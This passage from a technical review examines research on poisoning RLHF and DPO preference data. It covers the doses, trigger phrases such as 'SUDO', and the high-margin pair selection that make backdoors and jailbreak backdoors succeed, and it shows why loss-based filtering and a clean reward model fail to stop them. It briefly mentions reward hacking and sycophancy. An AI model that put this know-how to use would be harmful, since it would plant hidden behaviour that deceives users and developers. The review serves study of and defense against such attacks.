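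| HH, Planned Parenthood, positive | 95.5 | 12.1 | 67.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 | yes |
| HH, Pfizer, positive | 94.1 | 11.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | yes |
| SHP, Pfizer, negative | 91.1 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 | yes |
| HH, Antifa, positive | 94.0 | 9.2 | 53.1 | 97.2 | 100.0 | yes |
| SHP, refugees, positive | 91.7 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 33.9 | yes |
| HH, Coca Cola, positive | 97.0 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 | yes |
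| SHP, Shell, negative | 91.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | no |
| SHP, Coca Cola, negative | 87.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 | no |
| SHP, Coca Cola, positive | 94.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 | no |
| HH, refugees, positive | 95.4 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 | yes |
| SHP, refugees, negative | 88.4 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 | yes |
| SHP, Planned Parenthood, negative | 80.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | no |
| HH, Planned Parenthood, negative | 91.9 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 | yes |
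| HH, Antifa, negative | 82.8 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 55.7 | yes |
| HH, Shell, negative | 86.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 | yes |
| HH, Coca Cola, negative | 71.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 | yes |
| HH, Pfizer, negative | 77.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | no |
| HH, refugees, negative | 72.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | no |

Eleven of the twelve positive cases met the criterion of a rising trend that reaches at least 10%, as did seven of the twelve negative cases. The five negative cases that failed ended at 3% or less. The policies that met the criterion ranged from one that praises Pfizer in nearly every answer to one that criticizes Coca Cola in one answer out of nine.

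The negative results on HH are also the least certain, because the language model that judged tone agreed with human checkers on only 80% of these answers, compared with 93% of the positive ones. Tone was harder to control in the negative cases too. After three rounds, 99.8% of answers in the negative Planned Parenthood case mentioned the organization, but only 75.2% did so negatively.

The strongest attacks would be easy to notice, because the policy mentions the entity even when the question is unrelated. Baumgärtner and colleagues call such results over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker might prefer the policy to mention the entity only on certain prompts. They did not test this kind of attack.

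### Two conditions for success

Baumgärtner and colleagues draw two cutoffs from these results. The first is that a reward model has to prefer the attacker's answer in at least 82.8% of test pairs for the attack to succeed. This is the lowest figure among the successful attacks, apart from one exception (negative Coca Cola on HH, at 71.4%). The second is that every attack succeeded when the target answer appeared more than 5.3% of the time after SFT, which is the highest figure among the failed attacks.

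Exceeding the reward model cutoff is close to necessary for success but not sufficient, since three of the six failures lie above it. Exceeding the SFT cutoff of 5.3% was sufficient in these runs but not necessary, since all twelve cases above it succeeded and so did six of the twelve at or below it. Every case above 5.3% also had a reward model figure of at least 87.7%, so these runs don't test whether frequent target answers would make up for a weaker reward model.

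The conditions do not fully explain the results, because two cases with nearly identical figures ended very differently. In the positive refugees case on HH, the target answer appeared 3.1% of the time after SFT and the reward model figure was 95.4%. In the positive Coca Cola case on SHP, the figures were 3.2% and 94.0%. After three rounds, the target answer appeared 99.7% of the time in the first case and 6.1% in the second.

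The paper also concludes that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean policy that already gives the target answer more than 5.3% of the time. The evidence doesn't establish this, because every policy in the study was trained on poisoned SFT data, and the attack succeeded on several that started below that rate. Sanderson and colleagues later poisoned the SFT data and the comparisons separately.

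### How 32 samples and three rounds amplify a rare answer

If the policy gives the target answer with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once among 32 samples is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

The chance that at least one sample gives the target answer is 82% at $p=5.3\%$, 28% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. These figures assume that $p$ is the same for every prompt. If the policy gives the target answer often on a few prompts and never on the rest, fewer prompts will have a target answer to select.

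The right value for this formula may not be 5.3%. The paper's text treats that figure as the rate at which the SFT policy writes target answers, but the caption of its results plot describes the percentages as shares of top-ranked answers. The caption's description fits the data better. Fine-tuning normally reproduces roughly the frequencies in its training data, yet on SHP the figure after SFT reaches 31% when only about 5% of the SFT examples contained the attacker's answer. If 5.3% is the share of prompts on which the target answer ranks first among 32, the policy could be writing it in as few as 0.17% of samples.

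The growth from round to round can be estimated under either reading. Let $q$ be the chance that the reward model ranks a target answer first when it is the only one among the 32. While $p$ is small, the share of selected answers that contain the target is about $32\,q\,p$. If the policy then reproduces that share after fine-tuning, the next round starts from

$$p_{\text{next}}\approx 32\,q\,p.$$

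A reward model with no preference picks the target answer one time in 32, so $p$ stays the same. With $q=20\%$, each round multiplies $p$ by 6.4, so it rises from 0.5% to 3.2% and then to about 20%. Growth slows only when most prompts have several target answers among the 32 candidates.

This explains the difference between the two matched cases better than the reward model figures do. In the refugees case, the rate grew by a factor of 6.5 in the first round, which implies that $q$ was about 20%. In the Coca Cola case, it grew by a factor of 1.2, so $q$ was about 4%, just above the break-even point of 3.1%. The reward model tests used PaLM 2's text, but selection uses the policy's own answers. The SHP reward models may have given high scores to PaLM 2's style as much as to the entity, and a policy built on FLAN-T5 may not write in that style. The paper does not test this explanation.

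*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes a general theorem about how selection changes the frequency of a behavior when a developer draws $k$ independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to show the behavior, selection can't make it less common, and drawing more answers can't weaken the effect. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to show it, the result reverses. The effect therefore depends on how the scores rank the answers that the policy writes.

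Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, provide a useful check on the sampling arithmetic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give either a good answer that contains the word "AI" or a bad answer without it, about equally often. A language model then ranked samples from this policy by quality, and the top- and bottom-ranked answers to each prompt became comparisons for training a reward model. In a version without a trigger, best-of-N selection gave these results:

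| Answers sampled per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answers containing "AI" | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Prompts expected to have at least one such answer | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 99.99% |

The second row shows the values from the formula above with $p=45.4\%$. With two or more samples, the selected share is only slightly below these values, so the reward model usually picked an answer with "AI" when one was available.

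### Smaller doses

Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained reward models on fewer injected pairs and on poison without wrong-tone answers. The table shows the results averaged over entities and tones.

| Dataset and poison | Injected pairs | Prefers the attacker's answer to the original preferred one | Prefers the original preferred answer to a wrong-tone mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, none | 0 | 22.2% | 77.8% |
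| HH, mixed pairs | 1,000 (2.3%) | 86.2% | 20.6% |
| HH, no wrong-tone answers | 1,000 (2.3%) | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| HH, mixed pairs, main experiment | 2,000 (4.6%) | 87.8% | 78.7% |
| SHP, none | 0 | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| SHP, mixed pairs | 2,000 (0.6%) | 78.7% | 61.0% |
| SHP, no wrong-tone answers | 2,000 (0.6%) | 98.1% | 2.0% |
| SHP, mixed pairs, main experiment | 3,500 (1%) | 89.8% | 70.9% |

Halving the amount of poisoned data on HH hardly weakened the average preference for the attacker's answer, but it removed most of the control over tone. The composition of the poisoned data mattered more than the amount. When all 1,000 pairs favored a mention over a rejected answer, the reward models scored the mention higher almost every time, whatever its tone. An attacker who only wants a brand name to appear could therefore use fewer pairs than one who also wants to control what the policy writes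 about it.

At these smaller doses, the researchers measured only the reward models and did not train policies against them. The study therefore gives no dose-response curve for the policy and can't show whether 1% is close to a threshold. A reward model that passes the 82.8% cutoff at a lower dose might still fail to change the policy, as three did in the main experiment.

Hahm and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of dose on best-of-N. They mixed comparisons in which only the preferred answer contains "AI" into Anthropic's dataset at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%, trained a reward model on each mixture and used it to select answers. The use of "AI" in the selected answers rose visibly at 5% but not at 3%. The increase at 5% was about as large as with their original data, in which 41% of comparisons were of this kind. They did not train the policy on the selected answers, and repeated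 rounds of selection and training might turn a weak preference at 3% into a visible effect.

### Reranking with a clean reward model

To approximate an attack that poisons only the SFT data, Baumgärtner and colleagues re-ranked their poisoned policies' answers with a clean reward model. After SFT and after the first round, the clean model ranked few target answers first, even though the samples contained them and the poisoned reward model scored them higher. It did not often select target answers unless most of the samples mentioned the entity.

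This suggests that a simple defense is to take the reward model's comparisons from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the SFT data. A clean reward model in the first round would give the policy few target answers to imitate, so later rounds would have little to amplify. But the experiment only simulates this defense, because the researchers did not fine-tune a policy on the clean reward model's selections, and the policies from later rounds had already trained on answers that a poisoned reward model chose.

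The defense also depends on the target answers being no better than the alternatives. Hahm and colleagues ranked their policy's answers with four public reward models unconnected to the biased data. When two answers were otherwise similar, these models scored the one with "AI" higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs. Selection still made "AI" more common, because the policy's answers with the word were far better than those without it. Even when the difference in quality was slight, selecting from 16 answers with the researchers' own reward model raised the share of answers with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. When there was no clear difference, the share did not rise. If an attacker supplies well-written SFT examples, selection with an unpoisoned reward model might therefore make the target behavior more common.

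Africa and Mani similarly found that the results depended on the behavior when they used a public reward model for rejection sampling on models they had deliberately corrupted. Training on the selected answers generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, but increased sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's wrong answer. Training on one unselected answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model detected the behavior. Training on unselected answers did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that selection caused that increase.

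### Would PPO behave the same way?

Baumgärtner and colleagues did not run PPO, but they suggest that it would also be vulnerable, because the reward rose throughout their training. This is weak evidence, since successful training raises the reward whether or not the reward model is poisoned. Rando and Tramèr's reward models were also badly corrupted by amounts of poisoned data too small to give the PPO policy a backdoor.

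PPO and best-of-N training also amplify rare answers at different speeds. In the two-answer model of PPO, an answer that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. Best-of-N training multiplies a small $p$ by $32\,q$ in each round, so with $q=20\%$, starting ten times rarer adds little more than one round. Best-of-N also keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, and its fine-tuning step has no KL penalty.

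In Hahm and colleagues' main experiment, a trigger made the policy more likely to give good answers containing "AI", and all the methods used the same biased comparisons. PPO and DPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, while selecting the best of 16 answers without further training raised it from 20% to 60%. This supports the conjecture for a policy whose target answers already score much higher than its other answers.

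PPO had a much weaker effect on ordinary models, which lacked this built-in link between "AI" and quality. When trained against reward models that had learned from the same comparisons, Qwen3-4B went from 10.0% to 21.4% and Llama-3.2-3B from 11.0% to 15.0%, measured when answer quality was highest during training. The size of the score gap between answers with and without "AI" probably explains much of the difference. In the main experiment, the reward model scored the special policy's answers with "AI" 8.5 points higher on average, but the gap was only 0.6 points when the two answers were otherwise similar.

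PPO can thus amplify a poisoned preference, but the doses of 1% and 4.6% that worked with best-of-N training may not work with PPO. Running PPO from the same SFT policies against the same 24 poisoned reward models would test this directly.

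## Direct preference optimization: thresholds, selected pairs and measured curves

In published measurements, DPO needs roughly as much poison as PPO to acquire a jailbreak backdoor when attackers choose comparisons at random, and less when they use a trained model to choose them. These results only partly support the expectation that DPO is easier to poison because it lacks two steps found in PPO and best-of-N training. In those methods, the poison has to pass through a reward model, and the policy then has to write an answer of the kind the attacker wants.

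### How a poisoned comparison moves the policy

Let $z$ be the DPO margin of a comparison, the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. It equals $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The comparison then contributes this gradient to the loss:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

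The bracketed term is the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In a jailbreak backdoor, $x$ contains the trigger, $y_w$ is the harmful answer and $y_l$ is the refusal. Each training step on such a pair therefore favors the harmful answer over the refusal, even if the policy would never have written that answer itself.

The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the policy then learns from the clean majority to refuse whether or not the trigger is present. If the clean comparisons reach a margin of +2 and the poisoned ones reach −2, the clean weight falls to 0.12 and the poisoned weight rises to 0.88. A poisoned share of 0.5% then supplies 3.6% of the total weight. At margins of +4 and −4, it supplies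 22%. Poisoned comparisons can therefore gain influence as the policy learns the rest of the data, which may be one reason why extra passes over the data help the attacker.

The value of $\beta$ determines how far a comparison can move the policy before the comparison's weight falls. To reach a margin of 2 with $\beta=0.1$, the policy has to change the odds between the two answers by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, while with $\beta=0.5$ it only has to change them by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55.

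DPO trains the policy directly with the loss used to train reward models. Rando and Tramèr's reward models misranked most pairs containing the trigger when 0.5% of the preference data was poisoned, so a DPO policy might well learn the reversed ranking at a similar poisoning rate. But a backdoor also requires the policy to generate the harmful answer.

### Random and selected poison in three models

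Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons and the same kind of attack as Rando and Tramèr, which adds a trigger to the prompt and flips the label. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with $\beta=0.1$, updating only a small set of added weights.

The selected attack first trains a policy on clean data with DPO and calculates every comparison's margin under that policy. It then poisons the comparisons with the largest margins, where the clean policy agrees most strongly with the annotators. RankPoison's quality filter does the opposite, keeping comparisons with small score gaps so that flipping them does little damage to safety.

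The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The drop is the clean reward score for answers without the trigger minus the score for answers with it. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Poisoned share | Poisoned count | Drop, random, 2 passes | Drop, random, 5 passes | Drop, selected, 2 passes | Drop, selected, 5 passes | GPT-4 rating, random, 5 passes | GPT-4 rating, selected, 5 passes |
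|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 2.46 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 1.32 | 2.95 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 0.41 | 3.02 | 5.42 | 5.55 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.12 | 4.26 | 4.93 | 5.80 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Random poison had no clear effect up to 1%. The drops at these doses ranged from −0.2 to about 0.6 across all numbers of passes, which gives a rough idea of the noise. At 4%, the effect was within that range after two passes but clear after five. At 5%, it was clear after two. The threshold for random poison therefore depends on the number of passes, and the study tested no doses between 1% and 4%.

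Selected poison had a partial effect at 0.5%. After five passes, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 3.42, close to the 3.43 for 4% random poison, which supports the paper's claim that 212 selected comparisons can match a much larger random set. But after two passes the rating was only 2.09, against 1.99 for 0.5% random poison. At 4%, selected poison had almost its full effect after two passes.

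From 1% upward, selected comparisons had a larger effect on the other two models than on Llama 2. These are the drops in clean reward score after five passes:

| Poisoned share | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

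In Mistral, 1% selected poison had a larger effect than 5% random poison. Selection mattered less for Gemma at high doses, because random poison was already very effective. With 4% random poison and two passes, Gemma's score dropped by 4.72, but Llama 2's dropped by only 0.41. The same Llama-based reward model scored all three models, so different scoring models can't explain this gap.

Pathmanathan's team suggests that selection works because it maximizes the error relative to clean training. A flipped comparison with a large margin would have a weight close to 1 under the clean policy, but the poisoned run starts from the reference model, where all weights are equal. Another possible reason is that the selected pairs contrast a clear refusal with a plainly harmful answer. Many rejected answers in this dataset aren't useful to an attacker, so a random flip may teach the policy little about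 compliance. The team didn't test this explanation.

Two more elaborate ways of choosing comparisons brought no improvement. The first took the top 5% by margin and kept the comparisons whose gradients aligned best with the average. With Mistral and a final dose of 0.5%, this reduced the drop from 1.62 to 0.55. The second spread the selected comparisons evenly over different topics, which made little difference.

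#### What the attacker needs to know

This attacker needs the whole dataset and a policy like the one the developer will train, because the selected pairs depend on the model. Among the top 0.5% of comparisons, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, far above the roughly 0.5% expected by chance, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not train one model on another's selection. If a large margin mostly identifies pairs in which one response is clearly more harmful than the other, pairs selected with the wrong model might still work better than random ones.

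Deleting suspicious examples did not reliably stop the attack either. With 5% of the data poisoned, removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poison, presumably because the trained policy had learned those comparisons unusually well. It caught much less of the random poison.

### How far the contrast with PPO goes

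The paper's abstract compares the 0.5% poison needed under DPO with at least 4% under PPO. The DPO figure comes from selected poison and the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr's random poison, so the two differ in both training method and attack. With random poison, both methods needed about 4% to 5%, and Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO in that case.

They also ran PPO and DPO with 10% random poison and the same $\beta$, and found similar results. To match the amount of training, they gave DPO two passes, and gave the reward model and PPO one pass each. But 10% is well above the threshold for either method, so this comparison can't show which would fail at a lower dose.

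Pathmanathan's team argues that selection helps under DPO but not under PPO, perhaps because PPO learns in two stages. The evidence on PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr, who gained no consistent advantage by choosing pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. But they measured this mainly by reward model accuracy and reported no successful backdoor from such pairs at 3%. They also chose pairs with a reward model instead of a DPO policy and ran PPO for only one pass. Running PPO on the comparisons that Pathmanathan's team selected at 0.5% and 1% would show whether the training method explains the different results.

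### Attacks without a trigger

Without a trigger, the attacker has to change the policy's behavior on ordinary prompts, where clean labels contradict the flipped ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested such attacks on Mistral and measured how much lower the poisoned policy's answers scored than the clean policy's. Flipping 25% of the labels, selected by margin, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Poisoning random pairs with a trigger worked better than poisoning selected pairs without one.

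When 50% of the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information, so DPO doesn't teach the policy to be safe or to prefer harm. An attack that matches this result has canceled the safety training but may not have reversed it.

For selected flips, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a figure close to the 25% result. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B reward model agreed with about 73% of the labels in this dataset. An attacker who flips only labels that agree with the learned preference must flip about 23% of all labels to reduce that agreement from 73% to 50%. This prediction is simplified because it treats harmlessness as a single feature.

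Some attacks without a trigger need less than 25%. Kusaka's team, for example, made DPO models' answers longer by flipping at most 5% of labels. In the clean data, the preference about length is much weaker than the preference about harm, so fewer flips can overturn it.

### Twenty-two models at a fixed dose

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with DPO. They left the SFT data clean and trained for one pass over the comparisons. Their first attack makes the policy mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration when a prompt ends with "What do you think?". They poisoned about 4,800 (3%) of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's full set by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the preferred answer to mention the entity. They measured attack success as the share of 8,552 triggered prompts for which the model's answer mentioned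 the entity, minus the same share for a clean model.

Averaged over the four entities, success ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. A single dose can thus have almost no effect on one model and change nearly every answer of another. Size doesn't explain the difference:

| Model family | Average attack success by model size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8.0 (0.5B), 29.2 (1.5B), 15.7 (3B), 31.0 (7B), 78.3 (14B), 54.0 (32B) |
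| Qwen-1.5 | 36.8 (4B), 81.9 (14B) |
| Llama-2 | 66.9 (7B), 12.0 (13B) |
| OLMo | 9.7 (1B), 15.0 (7B) |
| Gemma-2 | 10.6 (2B), 8.9 (9B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 (6B), 0.7 (9B) |

Results also varied within a model. Poisoning raised the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that mentioned Trump by 96 percentage points, but the share that mentioned Tesla by only 4. The averages give little support to the paper's suggestion that success may depend on how often clean models already mention an entity. Starbucks was the rarest entity in clean answers, with no more than three mentions per model, yet its success averaged 34 points, compared with 35 for immigration, 31 for Trump and 16 for Tesla.

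More training did not remove the differences between models. Training Yi-1.5-9B for up to five passes generally increased how often it mentioned Tesla and Trump, but by less than 10 percentage points and not steadily.

The choice of trigger had an even larger effect. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack at 3% with seven other triggers:

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
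| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| A row of periods | 20.6 | 1.9 |

When the trigger was changed from "What do you think?" to "SUDO", Llama-3-8B went from being almost unaffected by the poison to mentioning Tesla in nearly every triggered answer. The paper reports that triggers that don't fit the surrounding text tend to work best. This would make sense if clean comparisons containing the same words weaken a trigger, as they probably do with "please". A model that looks resistant in the main experiment may therefore be resistant only to the trigger used there.

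The second attack lowers answer quality when the trigger is present. The researchers flipped 5% of 61,966 UltraFeedback comparisons, choosing pairs of answers that were similar in overall quality but differed in one of four attributes. A public reward model then scored the trained models' answers, and clean models mostly received 40 to 75 points.

| Quality under attack | Smallest drop among the 22 models | Largest drop |
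|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions | 15.3 | 47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 11.6 |

Every model became much less helpful, including the Yi models that had barely reacted to the first attack, so resistance to one kind of poison is poor evidence of resistance to another. The low figures for honesty may mean that honesty is harder to reverse, or that the scoring model detects it less well. A weaker contrast in the flipped pairs doesn't explain them, because the answers differed more in annotated honesty (2.3 points) than in annotated helpfulness (1.9 points).

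### A dose-response curve from 0.01% to 5%

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose of the first attack for three models and two entities. They describe the result as a log-linear relationship and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The equation they fitted has the form

$$\log f=a\,r+b,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the entity in the answers and $r$ is the poisoned share. The logarithm applies to the frequency, not to the dose. The frequency is therefore an exponential function of the dose,

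$$f=e^{b}\,e^{a r},$$

which is nearly flat at low doses and steep at high ones. If the equation instead contained the logarithm of $r$, small doses could have a large effect.

For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fit is $\log f=143.37\,r-7.41$. With natural logarithms and with $f$ and $r$ written as fractions, it implies 5 mentions in 8,552 answers at a dose of zero, the same as the clean model's count. The next table repeats the calculation for other doses.

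| Poisoned share | Poisoned count | Mentions of Tesla implied by the fit | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.2 | 0.06% |
| 0.01% | 16 | 5.3 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 6.0 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 22 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 381 | 4.5% |

At 0.01% the expected increase is less than a tenth of a mention, and at 0.1% it is less than one. In all six fits, poisoning 0.1% of the comparisons raises the frequency by no more than a fifth of its clean value. The equation therefore contradicts the paper's conclusion about minimal doses. It suggests that the first 1,000 poisoned comparisons have very little effect and that later ones have much more.

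The fits are less reliable at higher doses. They can be checked at 3% against the main experiment, and at 5% by whether the frequencies they imply exceed 100%.

| Model and entity | $a$ | $b$ | Frequency at 3%, fitted | Frequency at 3%, measured | Frequency at 5%, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 93.94 | −7.22 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 58.04 | −5.68 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6% |
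| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 143.37 | −7.41 | 4.5% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 182.83 | −4.85 | 189% | 86% | 7,300% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 153.99 | −7.36 | 6.5% | 65% | 140% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 182.42 | −5.82 | 71% | 83% | 2,700% |

The equation works for Phi-2, where the attack was weak throughout. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B, it is wrong by a factor of ten at 3% poisoning, despite a reported $R^2$ of 0.97. Three of the six fits give frequencies above 100% at 5% poisoning. A good fit on a logarithmic scale therefore doesn't guarantee accurate frequencies. Replacing $f$ with the odds $f/(1-f)$ would give a curve that behaves the same way at low doses but levels off below 100%.

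The paper also plots both frequency and dose on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot would mean a power law, which differs from the fitted equation. The published coefficients are therefore best read as describing slow growth followed by a steep rise, for one fairly weak trigger and a single training pass.

### Changing the loss

Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with four alternatives to DPO's loss to test whether that loss is itself a weakness. They used Anthropic's comparisons and the attack that lowers answer quality. The last column shows the difference in helpfulness between the poisoned policy and a clean one when the trigger was absent.

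| Method | Drop in helpfulness with trigger | Drop in harmlessness with trigger | Change in helpfulness without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) resisted the attack best. It replaces the DPO loss with

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

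where $\tau$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Under DPO, a triggered comparison that no clean label contradicts keeps pushing the two answers apart. IPO has a fixed target for the gap and pushes back once the policy exceeds it. The authors similarly credit IPO's protection against overfitting. However, IPO also changed the policy most when the trigger was absent, so its lower attack success doesn't mean that it limited all the damage.

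rDPO uses the correction for random label noise, with the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ in the denominator. It made almost no difference to the attack on helpfulness and reduced the attack on harmlessness by three points. Poisoned comparisons with a shared trigger all shift the model in the same direction, so a correction for random errors is unlikely to remove their effect.

### Learning a preference without writing the answer

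*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* poisoned a larger share of the data in its DPO experiments than many of the PoisonBench runs did, but the effect was weaker. It poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make the policy express hostility toward AI whenever a prompt was about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was hostile and the rejected one gave similar information without the hostility. The experiments started from public SFT models trained on clean data and ran one pass of DPO.

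| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs with the hostile answer more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hostile answers to new prompts about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Qwen learned the attacker's preference on slightly more of the training pairs but wrote hostile answers far less often. To see how this is possible, suppose the hostile answer in a pair has a log-probability of −100 and the neutral one −90. If DPO changes these values to −95 and −110, the hostile answer becomes much more likely than the neutral one. But both are still extremely unlikely, and the policy may keep writing a third answer that isn't in the data. The loss would fall even if both answers became less likely, as long as the neutral one's log-probability fell further.

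Ranking the training pairs is also an easier test than answering new prompts. The policy could memorize them without learning that the whole subject of AI is the trigger. The experiment doesn't measure rankings on new pairs, so it can't establish whether the policy generalizes poorly or is better at ranking responses than at writing them.

The result is not very unusual, since Fu and colleagues also found success below 30 points in 56 of the 88 combinations of model and entity they tested. The strongest results in PoisonBench came from fixed phrases and a target as simple as one word. A subject such as AI can appear in many forms, and clean comparisons about it may contradict the poisoned ones. The BenchDoor figures come from single runs with two models, so they show that 10% poisoned data can be too little in some set-ups but don't establish a general threshold.

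### Triggers that vary

Most of these backdoors depend on the exact wording of the trigger. The attack on Llama-3-8B's helpfulness caused a drop of 48 points with the trigger used in training, "What do you think?", but only 2 to 19 points with six paraphrases, such as "What are your thoughts?". A trigger based on years generalized better. Fu and colleagues poisoned prompts labeled 2024 and 2025 and left those labeled 2022 and 2023 clean. The backdoor also worked for 2026 and 2027, while helpfulness remained normal for 2020 and 2021.

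*GREAT* describes an attack designed to work on any violent request that contains an angry remark, even if the remark's wording is new. The researchers generated thousands of angry phrases, grouped them by similarity and used the most central phrase of each group as a trigger. Their main experiments used SFT followed by DPO, with poisoned data in both stages. They poisoned 1% or 10% of the harmlessness comparisons, choosing only violent requests. The dataset has 8,578 violent requests, so they poisoned about 5% or 50% of those.

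The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1 on 200 prompts per test.

| Triggers in the poisoned data | Poisoned share | Violent requests with a trained trigger | Violent requests with a new angry phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDO | 1% | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| 100 random angry phrases | 1% | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| 100 central angry phrases | 1% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| SUDO | 10% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
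| 2,000 random angry phrases | 10% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| 2,000 central angry phrases | 10% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

With central phrases, new triggers worked as well as the trained ones at both doses. At 1%, the attack generalized best with about 100 different phrases, each appearing roughly four times. With more phrases, each appeared too rarely for the policy to learn the association.

The poison may not have caused all of the harmful answers at 1%. The policy trained with SUDO wasn't trained to treat angry phrases as a trigger, yet it gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests that contained them. Some of this may be a side effect of the poison, but much of it could reflect weak safety training. The 23-point difference between SUDO and these phrases is a better estimate of what the SUDO trigger added. An unpoisoned policy would settle the question, but the main results don't include one.

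*GREAT* also compares DPO and PPO at low doses, using Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. With central phrases, DPO produced 3 to 8 percentage points more harmful answers than PPO at both 1% and 10%. With SUDO at 1%, the share of harmful answers was higher for the trained trigger than for new phrases, by 26 to 29 points under DPO and 19 to 21 points under PPO. At 10%, this difference was larger under DPO for one model and under PPO for the other. DPO was somewhat easier to poison in most of these runs, but none of them showed a difference like the eightfold one between 0.5% and 4% in the headline comparison.

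## Poisoned fine-tuning data before preference training

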